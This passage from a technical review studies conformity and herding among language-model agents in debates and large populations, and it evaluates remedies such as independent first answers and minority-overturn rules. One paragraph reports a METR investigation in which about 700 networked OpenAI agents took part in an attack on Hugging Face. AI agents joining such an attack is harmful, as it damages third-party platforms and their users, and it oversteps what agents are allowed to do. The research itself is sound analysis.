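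Choi and colleagues tested such biases with Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, once an agent gave the right answer, it kept that answer for the rest of the debate. The vote was right 82.9% of the time after five rounds, compared with about 71% in ordinary debate. A real system cannot apply this rule because doing so requires the right answer in advance. In another version, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer, and the vote was right 75.2% of the time.

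Making agents more conformist thus improved the debate, but the plain vote was still slightly better, at 76.9%. A rule that stops the majority's supporters from changing their answers mostly preserves the result of the first vote, much as when only dissenters change theirs. The improvement over ordinary debate probably came from preventing changes that would have made the vote worse.

### How well the martingale fits real debates

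Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat from one round to the next, as the model predicts, and on most question sets it did. But their series begins with round 1, when the agents have already seen one another's answers, so it misses any change from their initial answers. On arithmetic problems, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 81.4% of the time, while the five agents averaged 54.0% after round 1. On grade-school maths problems, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. On the other five sets, the difference was less than two percentage points.

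The largest losses therefore came in the first exchange, before the series flattened. A martingale would not produce such a drop. Conformity might have contributed, but so might the longer prompts or a change in how the agents wrote their answers. We can't separate these explanations without a control that asked the agents to answer again alone.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how the agents' final answers are extracted. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier team's method of extracting answers from the agents' text, debate scored 75.3% on the grade-school problems and voting scored 67.0%. After they told the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

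Debate can also do better than the martingale model predicts. *When Debate Helps* (2026) treats the martingale as a null hypothesis and reports that debate persistently beat voting with a newer small model, Qwen3-4B, under the same debate procedure. In experiments with slightly altered copies of one model, debate helped more when the initial vote got more questions wrong that at least one agent had answered correctly. On those questions the right answer starts as a minority view, so debate helps only if its supporters keep it long enough to persuade the others.

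## Repeated influence in large populations of agents

Most debates involve a handful of agents and end after a few rounds. In other systems, agents keep rating products, ranking documents or posting opinions, and later agents see what earlier ones chose. The majority an agent sees is then partly a result of influence, because many of the earlier agents also saw a majority before they chose. A small early lead can keep growing as it attracts more choices.

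### How a small lead grows

Suppose agents choose between options A and B. Let g be A's lead, meaning the share of agents that choose A minus the share that choose B. If the split is 60% to 40%, g is 0.2. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that one formula closely described the choices of almost all the language models they tested:

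log-odds of choosing A = 2β(g + h)

Here β (beta) is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own lean toward A, which is negative if they lean toward B. If all agents choose this way, A's expected lead in the next round is

g′ = tanh[β(g + h)]

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, converts half the log-odds into a lead. Starting from a 60–40 split and with no lean either way, A's share develops as follows:

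| β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 77.4% | 92.9% |

Near an even split, each round multiplies the lead by about β. If β is below 1, leads shrink and the group returns to balance. If β is above 1, any lead that arises by chance grows until the group reaches one of two lopsided states. At β = 1.5, these are 93–7 splits in favour of either A or B.

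When peers are split almost evenly, an agent with β = 1 chooses almost as if it were copying one of them at random. A β above 1 therefore means conformist transmission, but not necessarily excess conformity. Suppose an agent sees the answers of 49 independent peers and chooses each option with the same probability that it assigns to that option being right. Its β will be 1 if it thinks each peer is right 51% of the time, and higher if it thinks they are more accurate. But once the peers have influenced one another, their answers are no longer independent, and the same β may be far too high.

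The agents' own lean complicates this. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees evenly split peers will choose A 69% of the time, and a group that starts out balanced will end up with about 99% choosing A. But if A's share starts below about 28%, the majority outweighs the lean, and the group settles at about 6% for A. Two stable states exist when β is above 1 and the lean, in either direction, is smaller than

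√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this limit is 0.27. With a stronger lean, the group always ends up with the option its members favour, wherever it starts.

### Groups that lock in an opinion

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, and a few were trivial, such as cats versus dogs. In the main simulations, each group had 50 copies of one model. At every step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of the other agents' opinions and replied with the one it supported. The agent had no memory and was not given its own previous opinion.

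For the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always moved toward the first. When only 10% of agents initially supported it, almost every group moved toward the second. On "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewable energy. Groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved toward "gender self-identification" from every starting point, so whether the starting split affects a group's final position depends on both the model and the question.

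The researchers estimated β and h for each model and pair, then used the formula to predict which groups could get stuck on the opinion they favoured less. They predicted this for over 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To test the predictions, they started groups with 95% of agents holding the less favoured opinion, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The predicted boundary separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the favoured one.

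De Marzo and colleagues also added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In one run with Gemma, 35 stubborn agents permanently shifted a group of 50. They report that in some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the ordinary agents are enough. In their equations, the number needed depends on the direction of the shift. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, it would take about 20 stubborn agents to move a group of 50 away from the option it leans toward, but only two or three to move it back.

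The paper calls a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. That outcome need not conflict with human values, and most of the questions have no correct answer, so the locked-in opinions are not conformist errors. The experiment also lacks a no-majority control. The researchers estimated h from prompts that always list other agents' opinions, and a model might answer differently if it saw no list. The formula fitted all five prompt wordings they tried, but some pairs could lock in under one wording and not under another.

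### Thirteen models and 48 songs

With more than two options and a public tally, early choices can also determine which options later agents consider. Hashemi and colleagues studied this by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. In the new version, 168,480 agents running on 13 models chose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a short personal profile with favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

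For each model, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds":

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw no information about other agents' choices;
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, which saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order;
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the same counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

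The independent world is a control for the whole population, and the eight parallel worlds show how much the outcome depends on chance.

The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations under influence, p, with its share in the independent world, q:

divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum is over all songs, and it is zero if each song's share is the same in the independent world and under influence. If two songs each had half the recommendations in the independent world and split them 90–10 under influence, the divergence would be 0.37 with natural logarithms.

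All 13 models diverged from their independent choices at both levels of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. The eight models that did not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, the least capable model tested, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

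Parallel worlds also ended up with different favourites. Under both levels of influence, a song's share of recommendations differed between worlds about twice as much for non-reasoning models as for reasoning ones. Early choices mattered a great deal, as the correlations between songs' shares show:

| Population | With independent choices, weak | With independent choices, strong | With the first 30 agents, weak | With the first 30 agents, strong |
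|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The last two columns compare the recommendations of the first 30 agents in a world with those of all later agents. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined which songs became popular, and the model's independent recommendations hardly mattered.

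Agents could recommend only songs they had picked from the list. If the counts led them to pick popular titles, those songs would collect more recommendations even if every agent judged the lyrics only on their merits. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Limited attention seems to explain part of the effect, but a substantial divergence remained.

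### Whether populations correct themselves

An early lead does less harm if later agents gradually return to the songs they would have chosen independently. To test for this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking.

People corrected themselves. Their rank correlation with the independent choices rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, and it rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. The language models' correlations changed in both directions, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence.

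Reasoning models herded less but did not reliably correct themselves either. A model such as GPT-5 also had less to correct, because its recommendations stayed fairly close to its independent choices. Each world ended after 720 agents, so a slower correction remains possible. The two-option formula suggests that some populations might never correct themselves. If agents' tendency to follow others is strong compared with their own preferences, a population can stay in a state that few of its members would have chosen independently.

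### How far the songs support a charge of conformity

The comparison with people is loose. Music Lab participants listened to songs by unknown bands, chose how many to sample and decided whether to download them. The agents read lyrics, always picked four songs and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people also saw the songs in a grid rather than a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is needed.

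The divergence measure adds another difficulty, because it gives more weight to a song that rises from a very small share. A song that goes from 1% to 20% adds 0.60 to the sum, while one that goes from 5% to 20% adds 0.28. In the independent worlds, the models' recommendations were already much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were, so other songs had very small shares. The "nine times" figure may partly reflect this difference in starting points.

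Position in the list probably biases the comparison in the other direction. In the independent condition, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, while most models hardly did. When the most popular songs came first, people may therefore have herded partly because of the songs' position rather than their popularity. If so, the comparison understates the difference between people and models under strong influence.

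No song is the correct one to recommend, so divergence is also not error. An agent choosing what to recommend to others might reasonably treat earlier recommendations as evidence of what others like. The differences between parallel worlds are more troubling. The songs and the model were the same in each, so much of the information that later agents got from the counts was due to chance. But even this doesn't prove excess conformity, because rational cascades can also end differently between runs. To establish excess conformity, an experimenter would need songs of known quality and agents with evidence of known reliability.

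### Larger models and stronger following

Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have lower divergence. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite tendency. In all three model families where they could compare two sizes, the larger model usually had a higher β, though the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5.

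Differences between the tasks may explain this. Hashemi and colleagues gave agents lyrics to judge, and their more capable models mostly reasoned before answering. De Marzo and colleagues gave agents two short labels and a list of opinions, and turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. With so little other information, a larger model may just be better at telling which opinion is more common. Neither result shows that capability in general makes a population safer or more vulnerable.

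### The effect of group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that meet in pairs and never see an overall tally. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The study uses 11 word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

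To simulate very large groups without calling a model at every meeting, the researchers first measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible recent histories. They then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Simulations that called the models directly gave closely matching results.

Groups of 24 agents departed from individual preferences in three ways. Some amplified a preference that agents already had when their memory was empty. Others developed a strong preference although their agents started out neutral. Others settled on the word their agents had initially favoured less. The outcome depended on the model as well as the words. With "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

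Larger groups were more predictable. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was:

| Number of agents | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Chance matters less in a large group, by the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If each agent independently chooses A with 55% probability, A has the initial majority in 63% of groups of 11 but 99.9% of groups of 1,001. Feedback can then turn this majority into a consensus.

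This explains how groups amplify an existing preference, but not how they reverse one. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because an agent's choice depends on its memory, and a model can favour one word at first but respond more strongly to meetings where it encountered the other. Testing the model alone or in a group of three would not show what a group of 1,000 does.

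The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations of model and words behaved differently. For example, large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young".

Agents in this game earn points for matching their partners, so they do best by adopting a common word. The results show that interaction can change which word a group adopts, but they are not evidence of excess conformity. Flint and colleagues define misalignment as a gap between individual and collective preferences, not as a conflict with human values. All agents in a group used the same model, and any two could be paired.

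### Temperature and biased consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied a similar theory to smaller groups that debate for several rounds. In her version, β is

λz/T

where λ (lambda) is how strongly an agent responds to each peer, z is the number of peers it sees and T is the model's temperature. The theory predicts that a collective preference emerges once this quantity exceeds roughly 1. In groups of about ten, random fluctuations blur the threshold, so agreement increases gradually around it.

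Okawa tested 11 models on two tasks with no correct answer. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or assigned a job to Jane or John. She also biased the agents toward one option by different amounts. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to nearly unanimous groups, while higher temperatures kept opinions mixed.

However, a low temperature also makes each agent stick to its most likely answer, so near-unanimity is weak evidence of conformity unless the experimenter compares it with agreement among agents that answer separately.

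Okawa's estimates of λ address this problem because she calculated them from how groups changed between rounds. DeepSeek V3 had the strongest tendency to follow its peers, and Llama models also followed theirs. λ was negative for the GPT-4.1 models, so they tended to move away from the majority. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano also became nearly unanimous at low temperatures. If the estimates are right, that agreement probably came from the agents' own preferences rather than from conformity.

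Other measurements also suggest that the formula for β is too simple. It implies that β falls to a fifth of its value when the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but De Marzo and colleagues found almost no change in the two models they checked. It also implies that β rises in proportion to the number of visible peers, but in three models they found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. Those models seem to have responded mainly to the majority's share, not to the number of agents in it.

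Okawa also ran a task in which answers could be compared with human judgments. Six copies of GPT-3.5 judged 148 pairs of responses, choosing the better response in each pair, where one was written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. At low temperatures, the group quickly came to favour GPT-3.5's responses and agreed less with the human judges. This comes closer to conformist error than the tasks without a correct answer. But there was no control in which the agents reconsidered their answers without seeing their peers', so we can't tell how much of the decline the peers caused.

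### Mixing different models

A group of different models may be less prone to tipping than a group of identical ones. Some models might switch when the majority has a small lead and others only when it has a large one, so the group reacts more gradually.

Okawa compared groups of three agents running on GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3. She varied the artificial push and measured the final lead on a scale where −1 and 1 would mean unanimity for one option or the other. The lead ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups that used a single model and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Estimates from the single-model groups closely predicted the results for mixed groups.

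Some narrowing would occur even without any interaction, because the single-model range covers three models with different preferences, and an average of their choices can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them. The experiment also measured agreement on tasks with no correct answer, so it shows that mixed groups agreed less strongly but can't show whether they made better decisions.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

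Unlike the experiments with songs and words, a real incident cannot be rerun many times from the same starting point. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were exchanging messages when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their joint participation does not establish conformity, because there is no matched run showing what the same agents would have done without their peers' messages.

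## Reducing conformist error without losing useful correction

A remedy for conformity should bring an agent's belief closer to the justified posterior. Making the agent ignore its peers can do more harm than the conformity did. In the running example with independent peers, the agent's belief ended up too high by 0.73 in log-odds, but keeping it at its private posterior of 0.30 would have made it too low by 1.22. If two of the peers had copied the third, staying at 0.30 would have produced the smaller error, 0.41 compared with 1.54.

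The same trade-off appears in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, where strict conformity produced 295 harmful switches and 349 beneficial ones. Blocking all of them would have reduced the number of right answers by 54.

### An instruction that blocked both kinds of switch

Hao and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using nine features of the first round. These included the probability of the agent's answer, the length of its reasoning, how many peers agreed with it and the size of the largest group that disagreed. None of the features requires knowing the correct answer, so a real system could use them.

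They then took the 20% of agent-question pairs with the highest predicted risk, 1,040 in all, and showed those agents their peers' answers with an extra instruction. It told them to re-evaluate the question independently, and to change their answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong or incomplete and why the alternative was better. A random 20% served as a comparison. The changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

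| | Highest-risk 20% | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful adoption | −1.4 (−2.8 to −0.1) | −0.7 (−2.3 to 0.9) |
| Beneficial adoption | −2.1 (−4.3 to 0.0) | −1.5 (−3.6 to 0.6) |
| Adoption from one wrong answer to another | −5.5 (−8.2 to −2.8) | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) |
| Accuracy | −0.8 (−3.5 to 2.0) | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.8) |

In the high-risk group, this comes to about 15 fewer harmful adoptions, 22 fewer beneficial ones and 57 fewer switches between wrong answers. The interval for beneficial adoption just reaches zero, so the loss of corrections is less certain than the other two decreases. The accuracy interval includes gains of up to two points among the treated agents, but only up to 0.4 points across all 5,200 pairs.

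The instruction failed to raise accuracy because the prediction did not distinguish good switches from bad ones. The model ranked an agent that adopted a peer's answer as riskier than one that did not about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team trained it to predict harmful adoption instead, that figure fell to 66%.

A separate test of the same kind of instruction covered the 294 highest-risk agents that had started out right and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. With the instruction, harmful switches fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. Because every agent was right to begin with, the test could not show whether the instruction also prevents useful corrections. Tests that use only wrong majorities have the same limitation.

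### Keeping independent first answers

The cheapest safeguard is to collect every agent's answer before any agent sees another's, and to store those answers. The system can then vote on them directly, or compare them with the final answers to see what the discussion changed. The costs in the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, which used five copies of GPT-4o, were:

| Method | Right answers | Tokens per question |
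|---|---|---|
| One copy | 75.1% | 700 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers and reasons | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The second round ran only on questions where the copies had disagreed, which kept the added computation low. Reconsidering alone changed the vote from wrong to right on 130 questions and from right to wrong on 75. A designer could therefore start with separate answers, let the agents reconsider alone when they disagree, and add discussion only if it improves on that baseline.

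Having agents answer separately does not correct mistakes they all share. If the agents never talk, they also miss corrections that only a peer could supply, for example when one agent has found a document that the others lack. When agents do talk, the system should still store their first answers so that a later step can recover an answer that an agent has since abandoned.

### Hiding names, ranks and groups

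If agents respond to who said something, the system can remove that information from their prompts. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of such information by having five agents handle a medical case in turn. The second agent proposed the treatment that clinical guidelines supported, and the third, which played a biased senior clinician, proposed a worse one. The final plan followed the clinician in all ten runs when the prompts of the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced, and in none when the prompts left that description out.

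This evidence concerns rank rather than majorities and comes from a single scenario. Soffer and colleagues found that group labels also changed how often models followed a majority, even when the labels were meaningless colours. Removing the labels would have reduced conformity to the model's own group but increased conformity to the other group.

Anonymity does not remove conformity. Hao and colleagues gave the peers in their experiments anonymous labels such as "Agent 1", and GPT-4o still had a strict-conformity rate of 29.3%. The work they cite on remedies includes *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which proposes anonymisation to reduce bias in debates.

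Hiding identities can also remove useful information. An agent that doesn't know which peers are experts, or which ones run on the same model, can't weigh their reports correctly. To avoid this, a system can hide identities from the agents but give them to the aggregator, which can use a formula to weight each report by its author's measured reliability.

### Sharing evidence instead of a head-count

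A system can also show agents the evidence for each answer without showing how many peers support it. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, all 13 models departed from their independent choices when they saw popularity counts, which gives some reason to hide those counts. But whether the evidence helps depends on whether agents can check it.

Reasons written by peers can make conformity worse. Hao and colleagues examined 98 cases in which an agent was right, had kept its answer when alone and had no peer who agreed with it. The agent switched to a wrong answer 68.4% of the time after seeing only its peers' answers, and 95.9% of the time after seeing their reasons too. Reasons also helped wrong agents that no peer agreed with. When at least one peer had the right answer, these agents accepted it 75.8% of the time with reasons and 60.1% without them.

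In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer after seeing its peers' answers but switched once it saw their reasons. Of these switches, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

In a further experiment, a single peer gave a wrong answer in different forms. The figures are the shares of cases in which each model adopted it:

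| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so we should expect lower rates in ordinary debates. The arguments were also longer than the generic text. Still, a plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive option for all three models.

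It is therefore safer to share evidence that the receiving agent can test, such as a source document, a calculation or a failing software test. If a peer claims a program has a bug, the agent can run the test itself instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds. Checking takes time and tool calls, and for some questions there is nothing to check.

### Asking agents to reason or reflect

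Weng and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on BenchForm. The first replaced the usual system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with personas meant to encourage independent thinking. The independence rate rose by 11.4 percentage points to 40.0% for Llama3-70B, and by 11.0 points to 68.6% for Qwen2-72B.

Conformity rates fell under all four protocols with peers. Under Correct Guidance, however, a lower rate means that the model corrected fewer of its mistakes. The personas therefore made the models harder to mislead but also less likely to accept correction.

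The second prompt asked the model to double-check its answer after it had seen its peers' answers and replied. Llama3-70B's conformity rate under the Trust protocol fell from 44.4% to 22.8%. Under the Doubt protocol, in which the peers' final answer is correct, the share of right answers that the model abandoned fell from 69.9% to 35.2%.

For Qwen2-72B, the same reflection prompt raised the conformity rate under Trust from 30.5% to 45.0%, and the model corrected fewer of its mistakes under Correct Guidance. Weng and colleagues explain that the model tended to drop its own answer after reflecting and side with the majority. A reflection prompt that helps one model can harm another, so developers need to test it on the model they are using.

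It is also unclear how much of Llama3-70B's gain came from reflecting on its peers' answers. The original prompt allowed only an answer, so the request to double-check also gave the model its first chance to reason in writing. Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to wrong majorities, but they did not test correct majorities. A fair test would give agents the same opportunity to reason when their peers are wrong, when their peers are right and when they have no peers.

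Asking agents whether they conformed is an unreliable check. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 answers in which the models had followed or been misled by their peers. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### Mixing models whose errors differ

Using different models can make a wrong majority less likely. Suppose two models vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the third voter is a copy of one of them and always gives the same answer, that pair decides every vote and the group is right 90% of the time. If it is instead an independent model that is right only 60% of the time, the group is right 91.8% of the time. A weak but independent voter can thus help more than a strong copy, but if its accuracy is below 50%, the group does worse than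 it would with the copy.

Hossain and colleagues' tests of three frontier models showed that choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence. A designer should measure how strongly the candidate models' first answers correlate on questions like those the system will face.

He and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the debates discussed below, and gave each a different role. They did not run the same debates with three copies of one model, so their results can't show whether mixing models helped.

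### Counting a shared source once

When several agents repeat one source, the aggregator should count that source once. Huang and colleagues studied a system in which seven agents quickly retrieved popular news reports and three checked specialist sources. The news story was false, but the agent that summarised their findings called it true in six of ten runs.

The paper gives no reliabilities, so suppose that each of the seven is right 60% of the time and says "true", while each of the three is right 70% of the time and says "false". If all ten are independent and neither answer is more likely at the start, the log-odds of "true" are

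7 × 0.405 − 3 × 0.847 = 0.30

which is a probability of 0.57. If the seven all repeat one report, the calculation becomes

0.405 − 3 × 0.847 = −2.14

and the probability falls to 0.11. Counting the source once reverses the decision. But if the seven really were independent, the same rule would discard good evidence and give 0.11 when 0.57 was warranted.

The aggregator therefore needs a record of where each report came from. Bara's experiment showed that grouping reports by similar wording is a poor substitute. Telling agents that their peers share a source is also unreliable, since some models ignored the note and one overreacted to it. If each report's source is known, a formula is a better way to apply the discount for shared sources.

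### Letting a minority overturn the vote

Minority Sentinel, the method that He and colleagues built, leaves the agents alone and changes how the system counts their votes. It works as follows:

1. Three agents answer separately, then debate for two rounds. In each round, they state whether they changed their answer and why.
2. If all three agree at the end, the system accepts their answer. If they split 2–1, the debate goes to the next step.
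3. The system describes the debate by 22 features. Ten concern the agents' behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its position, who introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side. Four describe the votes. For the other eight, GPT-4o assesses the reasoning without knowing the correct answer, for example by scoring each side from 1 to 5.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees estimates the probability that the minority is right. It has learned from earlier splits with known answers.
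5. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the minority's answer replaces the majority's.

Minority Sentinel overturned the majority answer in 48 of the 686 split votes, rightly in 39 cases and wrongly in nine. The net gain of 30 correct answers raised accuracy over all 1,754 questions from 74.3% to 76.0%. The minority had been right in 175 of the split votes, so the method recovered 22% of those cases.

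Asking a language model instead to read the debate and choose an answer did worse than keeping the majority vote. GPT-4o correctly overturned more majorities, 70 in total, but it wrongly overturned 94. Always siding with the minority would have produced 175 correct overturns and 511 wrong ones.

On grade-school maths problems, all 11 overturns were right, perhaps because the debate clearly shows when a minority has pointed out an arithmetic mistake. On science and maths questions from the MMLU benchmark, 16 were right and seven wrong.

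He and colleagues examined the nine wrongful overturns. Three involved ambiguous questions. In the other six, the majority was right and argued reasonably, but the minority behaved like a correct dissenter, for instance by holding its position and offering seemingly new arguments. In six of all nine overturns, the minority was the agent whose role emphasised resisting conformity. Its persistence may have reflected its instructions more than its evidence. This suggests a risk in combining stubborn personas with a method that treats persistence as a sign that a dissenter is right.

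The size of the gain is also uncertain. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of six question sets, using the same predictions they used to report the results. One set had only 33 split votes. With the best single threshold for all six sets, the gain shrank from 1.71 to 1.08 percentage points, and they chose that threshold on the same data too. The method produced a gain with each of 20 random seeds, but changing the seed only tests how the classifier's randomness affects the gain, not how well the thresholds work on new questions.

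The method needs labelled examples of split votes and an extra GPT-4o call for each new split vote. The call may be unnecessary, because the classifier still overturned 32 votes rightly and seven wrongly without the eight features the call provides. A designer could also apply the method to questions on which the stored first answers disagreed, to recover correct answers that dissenters gave up during the debate, but the classifier would need new training for those cases. The experiment compared the method only with a vote after debate, so the method might not beat a vote on the first answers.

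### Proposals still to be tested

After their news experiment, Huang and colleagues suggested several safeguards that the experiment did not test. The aggregator could weight reports by the quality of their evidence and each agent's track record, and update those weights over time. It could cap the total weight of agents that share a source, as in the calculation above. It could also be required to include a minority report that preserves the evidence against its decision, or to call for an outside check when opinions are unusually uniform or a few agents hold most of the weight.

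A minority report would keep a dissenting argument from being lost in a summary, but the aggregator might still ignore it. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a moderator initially favoured the correct repair for a faulty phone. Three engineers defended that repair, and seven analysts backed the wrong one. The moderator heard the engineers' case but abandoned its initial preference by the end of each of the four runs. A minority report would probably work better if it triggered a test of the disputed claim.

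Reviewing every answer on which agents agree could take a lot of work for each error found. In Kohli's experiment, nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on about 29 of those, so a reviewer would have to check about 11 unanimous answers to find one error. Those models had never seen one another's answers, so their agreement did not come from conformity. A narrower check would cover only questions on which agents gave different first answers but the same final answer. It would miss errors that the agents shared from the start, but it would focus on cases in which discussion had removed dissent.

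### Choosing what to try first

The table lists a first remedy for each common symptom. Each remedy still needs a trial with both correct and incorrect majorities that measures harmful adoption, beneficial adoption and the accuracy of the system's decisions.

| Observed symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents change many answers, but the vote does not improve | Agents change their minds anyway, or gains and losses cancel out | Ask them to reconsider without peers and compare the votes | Vote after solitary reconsideration and skip the discussion |
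| Answers depend on peers' names, ranks or groups | Agents give weight to uninformative labels | Swap the labels and keep the messages the same | Hide the labels from agents but keep them for the aggregator |
| Right agents give in once they read peers' reasons | Plausible arguments that nobody has checked | Replace the reasons with filler of the same length | Share evidence that agents can test |
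| Separate first answers are often unanimous and wrong | The models share errors | Measure the error correlation between first answers | Replace one model with one whose errors differ |
| Many weak reports outweigh a few strong ones | The aggregator counts one source several times | Trace the reports and remove duplicates | Count each source once |
| First answers disagree, but final answers are unanimous and less accurate | Correct dissenters give in | Compare votes on the first and final answers | Send questions with split first answers to review |
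| The minority is often right in split votes | The vote ignores the quality of the evidence | Count right minorities on questions with known answers | Test an overturn rule, with its threshold fixed in advance |
| A remedy reduces harmful switches, but accuracy stays flat | It also blocks corrections | Count beneficial switches with and without it | Allow a switch when an independent check supports the new answer |
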